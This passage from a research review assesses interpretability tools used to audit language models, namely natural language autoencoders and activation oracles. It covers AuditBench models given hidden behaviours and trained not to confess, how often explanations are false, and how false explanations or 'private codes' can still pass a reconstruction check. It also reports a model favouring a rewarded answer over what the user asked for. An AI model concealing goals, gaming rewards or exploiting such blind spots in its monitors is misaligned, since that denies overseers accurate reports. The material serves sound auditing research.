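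Researchers could also run the reverse test here, using the same NLA on the original Haiku 3.5, which never read the documents, while it wrote ordinary recipes with chocolate in them. If the explanations still mentioned known reward-model biases, the verbalizer must have been supplying them. An NLA built from the original Haiku would be a less informative check because it would have no information about the Oxford study. The verbalizers that Torrielli and colleagues used did detect secrets without training on the models that held them, but those secrets were common words.

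The audit's scoring does not separate the two sources either. A report could win by citing internal evidence that the model labelled its own behaviour as reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added this rule because an earlier rubric gave such evidence too little credit. Under the rule, a phrase the verbalizer produced from its own weights could contribute to a win.

#### Why the answer may be useful anyway

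The PersonaQA explainer would have associated Aziz with Pakistan whatever the target had learned. The NLA, however, could have learned about the fictitious Oxford study only from the audited model, through either that model's activations or the weights the NLA copied from it. Either way, an auditor learns something true about what the audited model was trained on.

This could be useful in a real audit, where auditors often need to find out how a strange behaviour got into a model. An auditor who sees an unfamiliar study in the explanations can question the model about it or search the training data for it. On this view, NLA training is partly a way to get a copy of the model to reveal what the original conceals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly describe the training as "eliciting the latent knowledge" of the model.

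To support the claim that the target was using the study when it wrote the recipe, an auditor would still need evidence from the target itself. For example, the auditor could change what the target represents about reward models and see whether the chocolate disappears.

The NLA's practical benefit also depended on the agent's other tools. When the agent could search the documents from the target's first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no advantage. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect behaviours it had already noticed to a common cause. It didn't help the agent find many more of the individual biases, and most audits failed even with the NLA.

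### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an audit's results depend on the way researchers planted the secret, which an audit of one model can't show. The researchers built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 behaviours that included flattery, loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on either example conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

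An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and with chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts and collected the target's responses, without looking inside the target. The most successful one had the target continue plain text outside the chat format and raised the success rate to 58%.

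Activation oracles were one of the two strongest tools that used the target's internals, and they beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with the oracle. Two of the prompting tools each succeeded in 15. Neither the oracle nor any other tool that used the target's internals helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

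Whether tools that used internals helped depended on how the models were trained. With the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from about 40% to 47% for models trained on documents, but made little difference for models trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by three to four percentage points for both kinds of model.

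Behaviour planted through documents may be easier to detect because the documents describe it to the target in words, which an explainer can pick up and repeat. Example conversations teach the behaviour without necessarily naming it. The Oxford study also used documents to plant knowledge, so the NLA may have had a relatively easy target in that respect.

AuditBench measures whether tools help an agent, not whether the explanations they produce are true. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes ignored useful evidence, misread it, or followed a distraction. The oracle's raw output was too long and noisy to use as it was, so the researchers filtered it in several stages. An agent may therefore fail an audit despite receiving an accurate explanation, or succeed by talking with the target after a vague or partly wrong explanation pointed it in the right direction.

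### How the planting affects the result

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by taking a finished model and training it intensively on one subject. In 2025 Minder and colleagues showed that this leaves strong traces in the model's activations, even on text unrelated to the subject. An explainer that detects such a trace may be detecting the recent training more than the behaviour. A trait that developed gradually during ordinary training might not leave such an obvious trace.

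Mixing unrelated data into training weakens the traces it leaves in a model. Cywiński and colleagues trained their Taboo models on 90% ordinary chat data, so the oracle's 21% result is more convincing than it would be for a model trained on Taboo alone.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of training more directly. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known trait.) They planted three harmless quirks in small models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the amount of training so that the resulting models displayed the quirk about equally often.

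One method imitated how a quirk might arise naturally. The researchers rewrote or added to the data from a normal stage in the model's development, so the model picked up the quirk alongside everything else it was learning. They made further versions by training clean models from a different family on conversations produced by the quirky ones.

An oracle's success varied widely between versions of the target model that behaved similarly. Versions that acquired the quirk during normal development or learned it from another model's conversations were often among the hardest to read. But no simple ranking of methods held across all the quirks and models, so researchers can't correct an oracle's score based on the method that produced the target.

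Szablewski and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that scores on planted quirks predict success on natural ones. Their own models are small, and even their more natural method starts with a trait that someone chose and wrote into the data. Some accidental traits may also be easier to read than a carefully hidden quirk. The early Claude model's habit of replying in Russian, for example, showed up repeatedly in its explanations.

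A planted answer lets researchers check only the part of an explanation that concerns it. If an oracle reports that a model is hiding the word "moon" and is about to give an easier clue, they can check "moon" against their records, but they have no record of what the model was about to do. They also need to count how often the oracle gives "moon" for models with other secrets, as Torrielli and colleagues did, because an oracle that often gives "moon" will sometimes be right by chance.

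## How often are an explainer's claims false?

Researchers can check an explainer's claims against the text the target model was processing when they recorded the activation. Every activation has such a text, so they can estimate how often the claims are false in general, not only in cases where they planted an answer.

Another language model acts as the judge. It splits an explanation into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own, then checks each one against the text. In the Jonn Hart explanation, for example, the judge would pass the claim that the passage ends on a person's real name but fail each invented name.

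Studies measure false claims differently. Lek and colleagues call a claim supported if the text states or implies it, contradicted if the text rules it out, and unsupported if the text does neither. Their judge must quote the relevant words before it marks a claim as supported or contradicted. It does not assess claims about the target's hidden computation or about what comes next in the text. Bazzani and Mossing also exclude predictions and uncheckable claims, but they calculate accuracy only over claims their judge graded correct or incorrect.

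These choices can change the measured rate of false claims considerably. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, of which three are supported, two are contradicted, four are unsupported and one is a prediction. Lek and colleagues' rule excludes the prediction and counts both contradicted and unsupported claims as failures, so six of the remaining nine fail, or 67%. If a judge also excluded the unsupported claims, two of five would fail, or 40%.

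Two studies report different rates for what appears to be the same explainer, an NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, while Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, gives a false-claim rate of 74.7%. The gap may come partly from different definitions of a false claim, but the studies also used different texts and judges.

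### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and sort them by how specific they were. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, such as a claim that a passage was about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. It supported 28% of claims that named an entity, such as a historical figure called Jungjong, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Haiku sometimes miscategorised claims, so the difference between 28% and 24% may mean little, but the gap between themes and the more specific claims is large.

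False claims usually stayed close to the topic. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real set of royal annals that the text didn't mention. Bazzani and Mossing report a similar error from their own NLA, for a notice about a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The explanation correctly described a university event promoting Korean, but placed it at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

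Claims about details may be false more often because the activation contains less information about them. Dingeto trained probes on the activations that Qwen's NLA reads and scored them on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The probes scored about 18% on the gist of the text and about 6% on specific facts. Dingeto also took 316 false claims for which the right answer was a single token, applied the target's own output layer to the activation, and checked whether that token ranked in the top 50. It did for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and for 10.1% near the end of the network.

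So in most of these cases the verbalizer probably did not have access to the right detail, at least in any form these methods could detect, though a more flexible method might find more. But the verbalizer had learned to write in a format full of names and quotations, and it supplied them anyway.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly recommend reading explanations for their themes instead of their individual claims, although about a third of the thematic claims were also false. A theme is also easier to guess than a name, so a correct theme is weaker evidence that the explainer recovered much from the activation.

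### Repeated claims and deleted claims

An auditor can check a claim about the input text by reading the text. A sign of reliability that didn't require the text would be more useful, because it might also help with claims about the target's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two possible signs.

Claims that the NLA repeated across nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers ran it on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often its claims at the final token also appeared at the earlier positions. The result makes sense if neighbouring activations share information about the text while the verbalizer's guesses vary from one run to the next. For instance, the verbalizer might describe a university event at all ten positions but name a different university each time.

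A repeated claim can still be false, because a verbalizer with a strong prior can produce the same wrong answer from ten similar activations, just as Li and colleagues' explainer kept assigning people to the countries their names suggested. Themes presumably recur more than details do, so repetition may partly reflect how specific a claim is. An auditor would want to know whether a repeated name is more reliable than an unrepeated one, not just whether repeated claims are more reliable overall.

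Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the reconstructor. They deleted one claim at a time, rebuilt the activation from the rest of the explanation and measured how much the error grew. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones, presumably because a related error, such as a wrong name from the right dynasty, still helps the reconstructor.

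These differences appear in averages but are noisy for individual transcripts, so the test can't reliably show whether a particular claim is true. The test also requires removing only the claim being checked. In a related test, Dingeto had language models replace single claims with false alternatives. About a third of one model's edits were invalid, mostly because they also rewrote surrounding text. These extra changes made reconstruction look about seven times as dependent on individual claims as it was.

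### Useful explanations full of unsupported claims

A high rate of false claims doesn't make an explanation useless. Lek and colleagues measured usefulness separately, by giving one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three different jobs:

- As the utility judge, it receives only the explanation and a multiple-choice question, and has to pick the answer.
- As the source-support judge, it receives the explanation and the source text, and marks each claim.
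- As the writing judge, it receives only the explanation and flags unclear wording, statements that conflict with one another, and repetition or filler.

The utility questions cover 12 properties of the source text, including its topic, its tense and whether it contains a certain name. The judge must also pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates, and predict whether the target will answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification. The table gives results for the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. All figures are percentages, and the behaviour score (macro-F1) weights the three kinds of response equally.

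| Target model | Text properties | True continuation | Target's behaviour | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of explanation taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

Even with explanations from the explainer that made the most unsupported claims, the judge picked the right continuation out of ten 98% of the time. The judge mostly needs the topic and the style to do this, so an explanation that puts the Korean-language event at the wrong university would still be enough.

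Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test, using pairs of closely related texts that give opposite answers to the same question. In their example, one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other says that Bob lent Alice a book. An explanation that mentions only that a book was lent doesn't help the judge decide who lent it. The researchers compared the probability that the judge gave the correct answer with the right text's explanation and with the other text's.

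The researchers ran this test on NLAs they had trained themselves, for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus. After the warm start, the judge gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability with the right explanation as with the wrong one. After a few hundred rounds of reinforcement learning, the ratio was between about three and eleven, depending on the model. (These ratios are geometric averages, converted from the study's logarithmic scores.) The explanations therefore carried more information about the particular text after reinforcement learning, even though 78% to 84% of the finished explainers' claims were unsupported or contradicted.

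### Does training make confabulation worse?

In the same training runs, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues report that FVE correlated with a "confabulation index" at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat throughout training.

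The correlations overstate the disagreement, because only half of the index concerns false claims. It is

I = ½ (R/R₀ + D/D₀)

where R is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and R₀ and D₀ are their values after the warm start. R started high and rose by at most about 11 percentage points, which increases R/R₀ by roughly 0.15. Writing defects increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation and ended at around 1.5, so D/D₀ roughly doubled. Most of the rise in the index must therefore have come from worse writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw in their NLAs. And any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

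A smaller disagreement remains because Lek and colleagues found that R itself rose. Differences between the models could explain this. Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than the three models Lek and colleagues used, and among the released NLAs, the two for larger models had the lowest rates. But four explainers are too few to establish a trend, and a lower final rate doesn't show that the rate stayed flat during training. The warm starts also differed, since Lek and colleagues used summaries written by a Qwen model rather than by Claude.

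The judges also differed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted verifiably false claims, while Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text doesn't support. A judge that is equally strict throughout can't produce a rise by itself, but its criteria could contribute to one if the kinds of claims changed. If training mainly added plausible embellishments, the broader count would rise more.

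Explanations may also have become more specific. In the Opus figures, the text supports 64% of thematic claims and about 26% of the others. At those rates, if half of an explainer's claims are thematic, 55% of all its claims are unsupported. If training reduces the thematic share to a quarter, about 65% are unsupported, although no type of claim has become less accurate. A shift toward specific claims would fit the harder utility test, in which explanations conveyed more about the particular text as training went on.

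Nobody has yet shown which of these explanations is right. Running the same judge on saved versions of both groups' explainers, and counting themes and details separately, would probably settle most of the question. The two groups agree that training to rebuild activations did not make false claims less common.

### Vague answers and leading questions

There are no comparable claim-by-claim figures for activation oracles, partly because many of their answers are too vague to judge true or false. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about Qwen's reasoning on problems in geometry, physics, logic and other subjects. A judge model classed 49% of the answers as vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is unsure about its calculation" is rarely false, but it is also rarely informative because it would fit almost any difficult moment in a maths problem.

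Other answers were specific but wrong. When Qwen was calculating the number of ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle's answer mentioned the letters in BANANA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a similarly confident but made-up answer about memorable brand names from their oracle.

An explainer can make fewer false claims by being vaguer, so a low rate of false claims isn't enough to show that it is good. When Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on questions designed to draw more specific answers, its measured hallucinations at first increased. They attribute this to the more specific answers giving the judge more to mark wrong. With all their changes, the oracle's score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. This doesn't mean that 15.4% of its claims are false, because the score averages four tests, including one of whether the oracle can identify the subject at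 all. Bauer and colleagues say that their oracles still hallucinate frequently.

Simple rewordings of a question can change an oracle's score by about 10 points, so a smaller difference between two oracles may not show that one is better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that their basic training recipe, which used a single narrow set of questions, worsened both the confabulation and the sensitivity to wording.

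They also find that an oracle's inventions are harder to recognise than a verbalizer's, because the question put to an oracle can introduce the idea itself, as when it is asked whether the target thinks its user is Russian. A verbalizer gets the same prompt for every activation, so if it mentions Russian, the idea must have come from the activation or from its own guesswork.

The false-positive rate can greatly affect how much evidence a claim provides, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an oracle is asked whether the target represents its user as Russian, and answers yes 80% of the time when it does and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A yes then only doubles the odds that the target represents the user as Russian. Now suppose a verbalizer's explanations mention Russian 30% of the time when the target has this representation and 1% of the time when it doesn't. The verbalizer misses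 the representation more often, but a mention multiplies the odds by 30.

The real rates are unknown, but some evidence suggests that verbalizers rarely mention a language by chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which Opus 4.6 switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations mentioned the right language well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

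An oracle's false claims resemble provoked confabulation more than a verbalizer's do, in that the question suggests what to invent. Confabulation may be easier to provoke in oracles than in patients. Most of Schnider and colleagues' patients answered none of the questions about things that do not exist, whereas an oracle usually produces an answer. Bauer and colleagues suspect that training encourages this, because the questions in the LatentQA dataset are often about details that are hard to recover from the activations, so training on them rewards guessing.

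### Claims that the text cannot settle

All the claim-by-claim rates are for claims about the input text, but auditors often care most about claims about the target's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld note that Anthropic, in its announcement, calls factual errors easy to catch by checking the original text but concedes that similar errors about internal reasoning would be harder to verify.

These rates may not apply to claims about reasoning. Such claims might be more accurate than claims about names, because an activation could represent the target's current plan more strongly than a name from several sentences back. Or they might be less accurate, because the verbalizer first learned to describe a model's thoughts from Claude's guesses.

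The rates also don't count omissions. An explanation isn't penalized for failing to mention a target's hidden aim, and Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators could mistake the omission for exoneration. Most of the texts were also ordinary documents rather than the long conversations and coding sessions that auditors usually examine.

Checking an explainer's claims against the source text can count its most valuable claims as errors. A judge looking for support in the text would probably have marked the early references to Russian in the Opus explanations as unsupported, but those references led the researchers to the faulty training data.

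## Can a false explanation pass the reconstruction test?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have a built-in test of their explanations that requires neither the source text nor a judge. The hope is that if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the explanation alone, the explanation captured what the activation contained.

The reconstructor's only access to the activation is through the text, so a good reconstruction shows that the text carried information about the activation. But that information may differ from what the text means to an ordinary reader. Suppose someone always calls green walls red and red walls green. A decorator who knows this habit could paint every wall the right colour from descriptions that are all false.

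Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that the test guarantees truth. They note that the training objective does not require an explanation's meaning to relate to the activation. Their claim-deletion test gave them reason to expect that more training would make explanations more truthful as a by-product, but false claims did not become rarer. Dingeto observes that the reconstruction score is still the number reported for these systems and the main one their users rely on.

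### Starting from falsehoods

Zhang and Turner (2026) ran the most direct test, which Denamganaï cites as a case of good reconstruction with very few true claims. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only the Claude-written summaries used for the warm start.

For one version, the researchers added the same sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added it to its explanations. Within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, the sentence had disappeared. It had used up part of the 150-token limit on explanations but, because it never changed, gave the reconstructor no information about any particular activation.

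For another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, which should have made it harder to remove. Mentions of Carthage still fell to 9% of explanations after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200.

These results show that training can correct an odd start when the odd material doesn't help the reconstructor. False statements are a harder case because they can vary with the activation and so help the reconstructor. Zhang and Turner therefore asked Claude to pick out the features of each text that mattered most for predicting what came next, and then to write related nonsense instead. For a text advertising a workshop on arpilleras, a kind of Latin American textile picture, Claude wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Despite its instructions, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, in this case the word "wheat".

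Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the finished explainers' claims on 1,000 new texts, with instructions to be lenient and give partial credit. Zhang and Turner call the claims that passed "plausible", meaning true of the text rather than convincing.

| Summaries used for the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
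| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods almost caught up with the ordinary NLA on reconstruction, while more than 99% of its claims remained false. The ordinary NLA's claims were about ten times as likely to be true, but someone choosing between them by FVE would have had little reason to prefer it.

The ordinary NLA's fall from 21% to 7.6% is also evidence about whether training makes confabulation worse. It agrees with the results of Lek and colleagues, whose models also included Qwen2.5-7B, though a shift towards more specific claims could again have caused some of the fall.

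#### Why the false explanations worked

Zhang and Turner suggest that a false explanation may pass the reconstruction test mainly because it contains a few true words. One test passage, about strength training, broke off mid-word at "exer". The ordinary NLA described marketing for exercise equipment for elderly people, and the other described a book on designing exercise programmes. Both descriptions were mostly wrong but correctly gave "exer" as the final token.

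An earlier post, *some observations about nla explanations*, suggests that the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, matters more for reconstruction than the other two. Zhang and Turner found similar evidence when they trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary. It reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 rounds, while the full version reached 0.70 in 780. Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor got 0.64 from only the last 12 tokens of the source text, which is also consistent with this.

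*nla thought anchors* instead found that the first sentence of an explanation mattered most when the activations came from a model working towards an answer. Which part matters most may depend on the kind of text. Either way, a short part of an explanation can account for much of the score, and the rest can be wrong without lowering it much.

Zhang and Turner also suggest that the falsehoods themselves carry information. Claude's falsehoods about a recipe probably differed consistently from its falsehoods about a lawsuit, so the reconstructor could have learned which kind of falsehood goes with which kind of text. They compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on numbers chosen by another model also picks up that model's favourite animal.

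Both accounts could be partly right. Giving the false explanations to the ordinary NLA's reconstructor could help separate them. If it rebuilt the activations well, the true words must have been enough. A sharp drop would suggest that the two halves had learned to use falsehoods as signals, although an unfamiliar writing style could also cause some of the drop.

A quick follow-up experiment used a warm start that trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. The finished NLA wrote passages in roughly the right style but with mostly invented content. Its FVE was 0.67, matching a new baseline. Three very different kinds of writing have therefore reached nearly the same score.

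These experiments used one small and fairly old model, and 20,000 documents compared with Anthropic's 100,000. The ordinary NLA was also poor, since more than nine in ten of its claims were false. In a larger model whose explanations are more often true, an NLA that started from falsehoods might not catch up with an ordinary one so easily. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, about 0.61, yet the text supported 64% of its claims about themes. The models and judges differed, so this is only weak evidence that a higher FVE doesn't imply truer explanations across systems either.

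### Changing one claim at a time

Zhang and Turner compared whole explainers. Dingeto used the NLA that Anthropic released for the same Qwen model to test how much the score depends on each claim in an explanation.

The audit measures reconstruction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. It then rescales the result so that 0 is chance:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

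Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations they were not meant to match. A language model then edits the explanation z to replace one claim c with a false alternative, giving z′. The claim's effect is the fall in the score:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z′)

In a made-up example, an explanation scores 0.84 and mentions an event promoting Korean, with Cornell gift cards as prizes. Changing "Cornell" to "Yale" lowers the score to 0.83, so Δr is 0.01. Changing "Korean" to "Spanish" lowers it to 0.70, so Δr is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.05, Dingeto would count the claim about Korean as grounded and the claim about Cornell as ungrounded.

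This test measures whether the reconstructor uses a claim, which is narrower than whether the claim depends on the activation. The verbalizer might have written "Cornell" because of something in the activation, but the test would still count the claim as ungrounded if the reconstructor didn't use it.

The explanations averaged 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims passed the 0.05 threshold. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. Random variation between edits was mostly smaller than the lowest threshold, so noise doesn't explain the result.

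Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound because the test misses a good deal. In one control, the activation definitely encoded a topic that a similar reconstruction-based method recovered only 28% of the time. Repetition probably hides some dependence too. If an explanation mentions Korean three times and an edit changes one mention, the other two may be enough for the reconstructor. The true share could therefore be several times higher, so the audit is better evidence about the score than about the verbalizer. It suggests that for most specific claims, a false alternative would have scored about as well.

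In a related experiment, Dingeto trained an NLA for Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and replaced true words in its explanations with false ones, looking for replacements that would barely lower the score. In one version of the model, a random false word lowered the score by 0.173 on average. The false word that kept the score highest lowered it by only 0.022, about 87% less. The unedited explanations scored only about 0.3, so this was a weak autoencoder. Still, anyone who could edit an explanation and recompute its score could hide a false claim almost completely from this test.

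### False words that carry information

An ungrounded false claim passes the test because the reconstructor ignores it. Dingeto also found false claims that the reconstructor relied on.

The activations came from artificial stories in which every fact was known. Each story named a character, a place and an object before the point where the researchers recorded the activation. An activity and a final discovery came after that point, so the activation could not contain them. The target was a small network trained on 120,000 such stories.

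In one story, Mia is in the forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's explanation described her at the market with a mirror, later painting and finding a shell. This explanation scored 0.94 on the reconstruction test.

| Claim | True of the story? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Paint | No | 0.14 |
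| Shell | No | 0.00 |

Changing "mirror" to another object lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.83. The reconstructor relied on that word, although there was no mirror in the story. It made almost no use of "Mia", the one true detail. "Paint" mattered most, even though the activation had no information about what Mia would do next. The two halves were apparently using that position in the sentence to pass on something else.

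Dingeto calls such words private codes and found them in all five runs of standard training, across two kinds of story. The term doesn't imply a plan to hide anything. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, any consistent link between a word and an activation can raise the reconstruction score, whether or not the word is true.

A second reconstructor can expose a private code between the verbalizer and the original reconstructor. Dingeto trained one that had never received the audited verbalizer's output, so it could not have learned any private meanings. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from between 53% and 89% with the original reconstructor to between 8% and 23% with the independent one, while true claims that had been grounded remained so. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, fewer of those true claims should have stayed grounded.

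The stories are much simpler than ordinary text, and their explanations follow a template with five words to fill in. The verbalizer has to put all its information into those five words, which may make codes unusually likely. The NLA for Pythia-160M, which was trained on real text, showed a similar pattern. Of the words it stated, 48% were grounded but only 6% were true. On the Qwen NLA, by contrast, so few specific claims affected the score that such codes can't account for much of it.

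### Paraphrase and translation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their Claude NLAs' explanations by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French, then measuring the drop in FVE. These changes should have destroyed any information hidden in exact wording or order. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. They found little evidence of hidden coding, though they think it would probably emerge with enough further training.

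Dingeto ran similar tests on the released Qwen NLA, with these results:

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

The reconstructor clearly uses the meaning of the text. This is consistent with the low figure for single claims if the score depends on a general impression that many words create together. Changing one word would then barely affect that impression, but hiding all of them would remove it.

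However, paraphrasing can't detect the kind of code in the Mia story. If "carrying a mirror" were changed to "holding a looking glass" or translated into French, Mia would still have a mirror instead of a compass. Paraphrasing tests for information hidden in the wording, but it preserves false claims along with true ones, so a private code carried by the false claims would survive.

In a more relevant test by Anthropic, a model rewrote explanations to make them coherent, partly by removing contradictory claims, and FVE fell substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably reply that this removes information, so a fall is expected and doesn't show hidden coding. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so some of the lost information may have come from false claims. This could happen without a code. For example, two of the invented names for Jonn Hart might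 together have given the reconstructor more information about the real spelling than either did alone.

Denamganaï proves that no score based only on reconstruction can rule out a code. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, and let σ be any reversible rule for rewriting texts, such as exchanging "Korean" and "Spanish" wherever they occur. Apply the rule to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before it starts:

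(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The two changes cancel out, so every reconstruction and the FVE stay the same, but a person would now read "Spanish" wherever the original had "Korean". The proof shows that such an NLA could exist, not that training tends to produce one. In practice, the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it keep the language close to ordinary English, and reconstruction could still correlate with truth among NLAs trained that way.

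To look for private meanings in released NLAs, Denamganaï swapped their reconstructors. The reconstructor for Gemma-3-12B converted each of Qwen's explanations and several short accounts of the conversation into activations, then picked the account whose activation was closest to the explanation's. It did about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor, so there was no sign of a private code. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the accounts had their original wording but worse when they were paraphrased, which Denamganaï could not explain.

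This result offers only limited reassurance, because all the reconstructors were poor at telling true accounts from false ones, which left little room for a difference to show. The two NLAs also probably learned from similar summaries by Claude, and a swap can't reveal a misleading convention that both learned from those summaries. So far, there is strong evidence for private codes in small artificial systems but only slight evidence for them in the NLAs that people use.

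### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the test would be incomplete even if every word kept its ordinary meaning. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs information that identifies it, but not information about what it does in the target.

Their main example, which the rejection-letter case extended, is an explanation with two parts. The first describes a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second claims that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the state, and the claim about softening characterises it by giving it a purpose. If the words are enough to locate the activation, deleting the claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.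 A correct account of the purpose, a wrong one and none at all could therefore score the same.

Šekrst and Geld give another example in which both descriptions are true. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 first represents Texas and then answers Austin, as Lindsey and colleagues showed in 2025 by intervening on the model. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so they would score equally under an idealised reconstructor that recovered only Texas. Only the first suggests how the model got from the question to the answer.

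Denamganaï measured a similar gap for simpler claims, about the content of conversations. A language model received an NLA explanation and had to choose the true account of a conversation from a list. With Qwen's NLA, the true account beat accounts of other conversations about 86% of the time, where 50% is chance. This fell to 62% when the alternatives were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed. The model got 56% even with an explanation of the wrong conversation, because the accounts themselves contained clues. It was almost always right when it received the transcript instead of an explanation.

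The explanations showed which conversation the activation came from but gave little help in telling which detailed account of it was true. Gemma's explanations helped about twice as much as Qwen's, but far less than the transcript did. Anyone with the transcript could check all of these claims, so they don't directly test Šekrst and Geld's argument, which is about a state's purpose.

In the claim-deletion test, related false claims helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld also cite this result as a sign that the score measures closeness to the activation, not truth. But related false claims are often partly true, so a measure of partial truth would produce the same ordering. The test covered only claims about the input, as they acknowledge, so it can't show how the reconstructor treats claims about purpose.

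#### When an edit changes what the model does

The best reply to their argument is that editing an explanation can change the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's internal state as it was about to complete a rhyme, and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited a few related words. They rebuilt one activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one, then added the difference to the target's own activation. About half the time, the target ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

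In a second example, Opus had instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and used the difference in the same way, Opus gave odd numbers more often. This result is harder to dismiss than the first because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a word from the explanation more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward.

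Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can change the reconstruction. They answer that "penalized" corresponds to a different activation from "rewarded", and the reconstructor produces the activation that matches the word. The evidence about what the state does came from changing the target and observing its replies, and the reconstruction score involves neither step. They also suggest a weaker reading of the result, in which the change acted much like adding a line to the prompt saying that even numbers were penalized. The state would then influence the choice, but it might be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief.

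The reply does refute a stronger version of the argument, that claims about a state's role never affect the score. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target and already understands English well. If softening bad news and judging social class produce different activations in the target, the correct description would probably give the better reconstruction in many cases.

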